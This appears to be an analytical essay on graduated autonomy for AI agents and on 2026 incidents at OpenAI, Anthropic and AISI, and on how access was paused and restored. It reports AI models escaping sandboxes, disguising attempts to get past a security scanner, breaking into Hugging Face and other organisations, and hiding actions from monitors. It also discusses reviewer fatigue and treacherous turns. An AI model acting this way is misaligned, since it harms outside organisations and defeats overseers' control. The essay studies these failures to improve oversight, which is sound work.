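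After a model update, an agent's track record may belong to a different system. In *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, developers rerun old tests, and the agent is automatically demoted if, for example, a new model makes a quality measure worse. But a test suite of perhaps a few hundred cases can't replace a record of thousands. Smaller changes can also make an agent different from the one that earned the record. Shao and colleagues found that saved memories alone could make an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The apprentice in Weber and Taneja's scheme stores every human correction and uses it in later work, so it changes even as it builds its record.

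*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks. At the top level of autonomy, called "self-improving", an agent may refine its own procedures based on their results. The agent would earn this power through a record of following its old procedures, but that record would start to go out of date with the first change it made. To keep the evidence valid, a company would have to treat each change the agent makes as creating a new system, and test that system before use.

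Finally, an agent planning a treacherous turn might behave well only because it knows someone is watching. The 3/n rule would then give a valid bound on its failure rate for supervised work, but none for the unsupervised work that promotion to L2 permits.

### Whether trust carries over to another skill

Agents can earn autonomy separately for each skill, so that being good at sorting emails doesn't qualify an agent to negotiate contracts. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a sales agent that decides alone which customers are worth pursuing but may only draft contract terms, even during the same call. A file that AI agents can't edit records the agent's level of autonomy for each skill. A fixed program can lower a level after a serious decline in performance, but only a person can raise one.

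A single score for the whole agent can hide what matters. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines trust T, stability S and risk R, each between 0 and 1, into one number for use in simulations:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

An agent with 0.9 for trust, stability and risk gets a combined score of 0.54. So does an agent with 0.6 for trust, 0.8 for stability and no risk. A company that gave both the same permissions would give a very risky agent as much freedom as a harmless one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends using several measures instead of a single score. A trading agent might earn permission to trade small amounts of a few widely traded assets but still not be allowed to borrow, transfer money or delegate its trades.

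Separate records for each skill still don't show how skills affect one another. *Incremental Autonomy* (Rovatsos, 2022) gives the example of a robot that walks safely and then receives arms for carrying delicate objects. It may now have to walk more slowly and keep further from obstacles, even though its legs and arms both work correctly. In the paper's other example, a care home connects an accident monitor to an assistant that controls devices in the room. The assistant misunderstands a command, the resident tries to correct the device, and the monitor reports the resident's movements as an emergency.

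The safest rule would treat each combination of skills as a new skill with its own record. That quickly becomes impractical, since an agent with 20 skills has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A company can instead test only the combinations that pass along money, private data or access.

An agent's failures in one skill should probably affect its autonomy in other skills more than its successes do. Misreading a new invoice layout shows a weakness in one skill, and the network-repair design reasonably demotes an agent only for the type of incident in which it fails too often. But if the agent hides a mistake or gets around a permission check while paying invoices, the cause may lie in the model that runs all its skills. The company would then have good reason to reduce the agent's autonomy in every skill until it finds the cause.

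### When approval becomes routine

All these schemes depend on people who check the agent's work. A low correction rate could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewer has stopped looking for them. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their formula and recommend monitoring the reviewers too.

If the agent makes errors in 10 percent of invoices and the reviewer catches nearly all of them, the correction rate is close to 10 percent and the skill stays at its current level. If the reviewer catches only 30 percent of the errors, the rate is 3 percent and the skill qualifies for promotion. Careless checking therefore gives the agent more freedom when people know least about its work. The problem gets worse at L2, because most payments go unreviewed and an error counts only if someone notices it.

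To measure attention, the company can plant known errors among the agent's outputs. If the reviewer finds 6 of 20, the catch rate is about 30 percent, and the observed 3 percent becomes an estimated true rate of

0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10

or 10 percent. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also needs a fair number of them, since a reviewer who finds all 20 could still be missing up to about 14 percent.

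Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as the agent improves. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 requests and a reviewer handles 50 approvals a day, the reviewer would see a real error about once every 20 working days. A faster agent also leaves less time for each check. At 400 requests a day, a reviewer has little more than a minute for each, and if the agent becomes ten times as productive, that falls to about seven seconds. *HAIF* includes a useful rule that a team must demote an agent immediately if the team no longer has the capacity to check its work properly, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

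Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent with bad aims could exploit a bored approver, gradually persuading them to accept riskier actions. They add that an agent that can earn money after a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, so a level 4 certificate would not guarantee that any person approves anything.

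The people who discovered the false missile alarm could compare several warning systems, but an approver who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. To check an invoice, the approver would need the original order and the supplier's bank details from a source the agent can't edit. Checking these takes longer than clicking a button, so a company has time to do it only for the most important decisions.

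Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount under human control, whatever the agent's record. With a fixed list like this, the agent does not choose which decisions go to a human. But the list needs to cover totals as well as single actions, because an agent could otherwise split one large refund into ten small ones.

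## How access was withdrawn and restored in 2026

OpenAI withdrew powers from its own models several times in 2026, for serious reasons, and later restored many of those powers. It had no formula for deciding when to grant a model more powers, and it judged for itself when the evidence was good enough.

### The long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed only limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

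One incident happened during an internal OpenAI test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for entries to be posted publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, got out and posted its entry.

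OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The model that posted the entry had been doing automated AI research. Its unauthorised post improved other people's methods and another AI system's work, and OpenAI could not undo that by taking away the model's access.

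In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to get hold of them even though they were private. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt. It said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read the whole record would have seen the plan, but the scanner checked one action at a time. This is more hopeful than a treacherous turn because the model didn't hide its intentions from people.

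OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model. It doesn't say when, or who in the company made the decision. Before restoring access, it made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been forgetting them during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.
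- It gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Both did little damage partly because they failed, which is a weak reason to consider them low-severity.

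The replay is also limited as evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it used. Even if the monitor had no serious misses in 30 cases, by the 3/n rule it could still miss one serious action in ten. Because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, the replay could show that it had dealt with known problems but provided little evidence about new ones.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Approval can become routine under this arrangement, because the user is usually waiting for the work to be finished and OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, which meant more interruptions.

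### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. METR examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

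OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. Larger restrictions followed:

| When | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | What OpenAI required before restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
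| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a model called Astra might be a critical cyber risk | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The same | New safety and security requirements, after smaller runs |
| From 1 September | Astra's most advanced cyber functions, except for a small group of testers | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Wider access for defenders to follow, with no stated test |
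| 20 September to 1 October | Frontier training and internal use of frontier models | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs, and attempts by other agents to break out |
| Reported on 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. When it slowed work on Astra on 7 August, it told the US government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

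### The August pause

OpenAI paused training in August partly because of a written rule, its Preparedness Framework, which sets a Critical level for cyber abilities as well as for self-improvement. A model reaches the cyber level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and the framework required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

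The rule therefore had more effect than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which didn't require the company to stop anything. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. OpenAI had a good reason, since it wanted the framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment. Still, outsiders can't assume that the rule that slowed Astra will apply unchanged to the next model.

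In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company adds that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, those products had better safeguards against harming outsiders than the model OpenAI was testing.

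The new monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers, which check the model's actions and reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a substantial amount for a company that wants to do as much research as possible.

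OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack with this system in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so staff would have had ample time to stop them. As with the long-horizon model, though, OpenAI was testing its safeguards against an attack it already knew about.

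When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, it referred to higher standards for safety and security but did not publish a score or name an outside reviewer who had confirmed them.

### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI combined staged exposure with staged release by giving different people different powers from the same model. A small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. People who defend computer systems would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards.

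OpenAI's tests help explain why it didn't rely on the model's refusals alone. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

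1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

It also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

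Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, were less reassuring. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's. AISI counted completed attacks, whereas OpenAI counted attempts, so a more skilful model could score higher in AISI's tests without being more willing to attack. But Astra clearly did not always stay within its task, and the fact that it attempted no attacks in OpenAI's tests is weak evidence about how it behaves in different ones.

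### The September pause and the restart

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused all frontier training.

The response was far faster than in July, but whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on what a model does after it escapes. It would have been more than fast enough to stop the Hugging Face attack, which took more than a day, but might have been too slow to stop the long-horizon model's GitHub post, since a model that has already escaped can publish a file in seconds.

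During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking agents look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

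OpenAI's justification was that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than finding no route at all, and it makes safety depend on people noticing an escape in time, so any flaw in the monitoring is especially serious. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported such a flaw from a review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

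OpenAI has not restored live internet access during training. It gives models an "offline world" of saved web pages instead, and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't say what the improvements to its safeguards would be.

Training a model offline protects the public, but good behaviour offline is limited evidence of how the model will behave when it first uses the live internet. The model can't damage a real website by visiting a saved copy, and it may detect that the copy never changes.

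### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these should ideally become safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this an aspiration because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

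A safety case differs from most of the checks in graduated autonomy because the developer has to make it before the system has a track record. OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, include the following:

- Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environment.
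- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach it to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and monitors would learn less from reading it.
- Developers should keep records that agents can't alter, and have a system that can pause a run automatically.

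Linked failures are a problem for safety cases too, because a single flaw could both let agents out of a sandbox and hide them from the monitors. A reviewer should therefore look hardest for weaknesses that the safeguards share.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. By November OpenAI had extended the idea to deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The reviews close part of the gap in staged release because a model must now pass one before staff use it for practical work. However, OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

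OpenAI also cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of taking more time to meet its standards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. In this case, OpenAI ran the tests before the public had access. But in its explanation, OpenAI doesn't specify how reliable the model would have to become, so outsiders could not judge a later decision to release it.

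### Failures before the checks were complete

Staged exposure assumes that developers can learn about a system while it has too little power to do much harm. Several of the 2026 failures happened at a stage that was assumed to be safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. As OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, models in development may not have completed their safety training. They can therefore be very capable before they learn to respect limits.

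To test an AI system realistically, evaluators may also have to give it the powers they are assessing. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real people and systems in ways their task did not require. Without internet access, they could not have done this, but AISI would have learned less about what an attacker could do with such agents.

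Running many agents makes this worse. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will escape is about 70 percent. If the agents can also send one another messages, one agent's discovery can help all of them. A developer who has tested one agent many times may still not know what a large group will do.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's August pause covered training for its latest models,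 while Anthropic chose what to pause based on how risky each environment was. Anthropic's approach interrupts less work but depends on knowing which environments are risky. Developers can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it believed its 1,200 agents were isolated.

AISI was more open about its own pause in one respect, because its incident report named three changes it would make before resuming its riskiest evaluations. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor the tests as they ran, and reassess how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then described how it had met these conditions with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its work around 1 October. It was still judging itself, but readers could compare what it did with what it had promised.

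### Whether the pauses show the system working

OpenAI presents its pauses as evidence that its approach works. It gave the long-horizon model limited access, found problems that tests had missed, withdrew access, and fixed the problems before restoring it. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer that never paused might be failing to look for problems. The company also lost time in a competitive industry by pausing, and it says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

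The main objection is that people outside the company had already suffered some of the harm, since OpenAI widened its monitoring only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By late October, after reviewing past activity, it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some American lawmakers have called for new legal measures, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act described by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

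Both views fit part of the record. OpenAI detected the September escape much sooner than the July one, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, so it seems to have learned from its failures. But it learned only from a real attack that it wasn't monitoring all the runs in which models used tools, which it could have found out in a drill. Hugging Face survived the attack, and OpenAI could examine the records afterwards, but a more capable model might do lasting damage the first time it escapes, or leave no reliable records.
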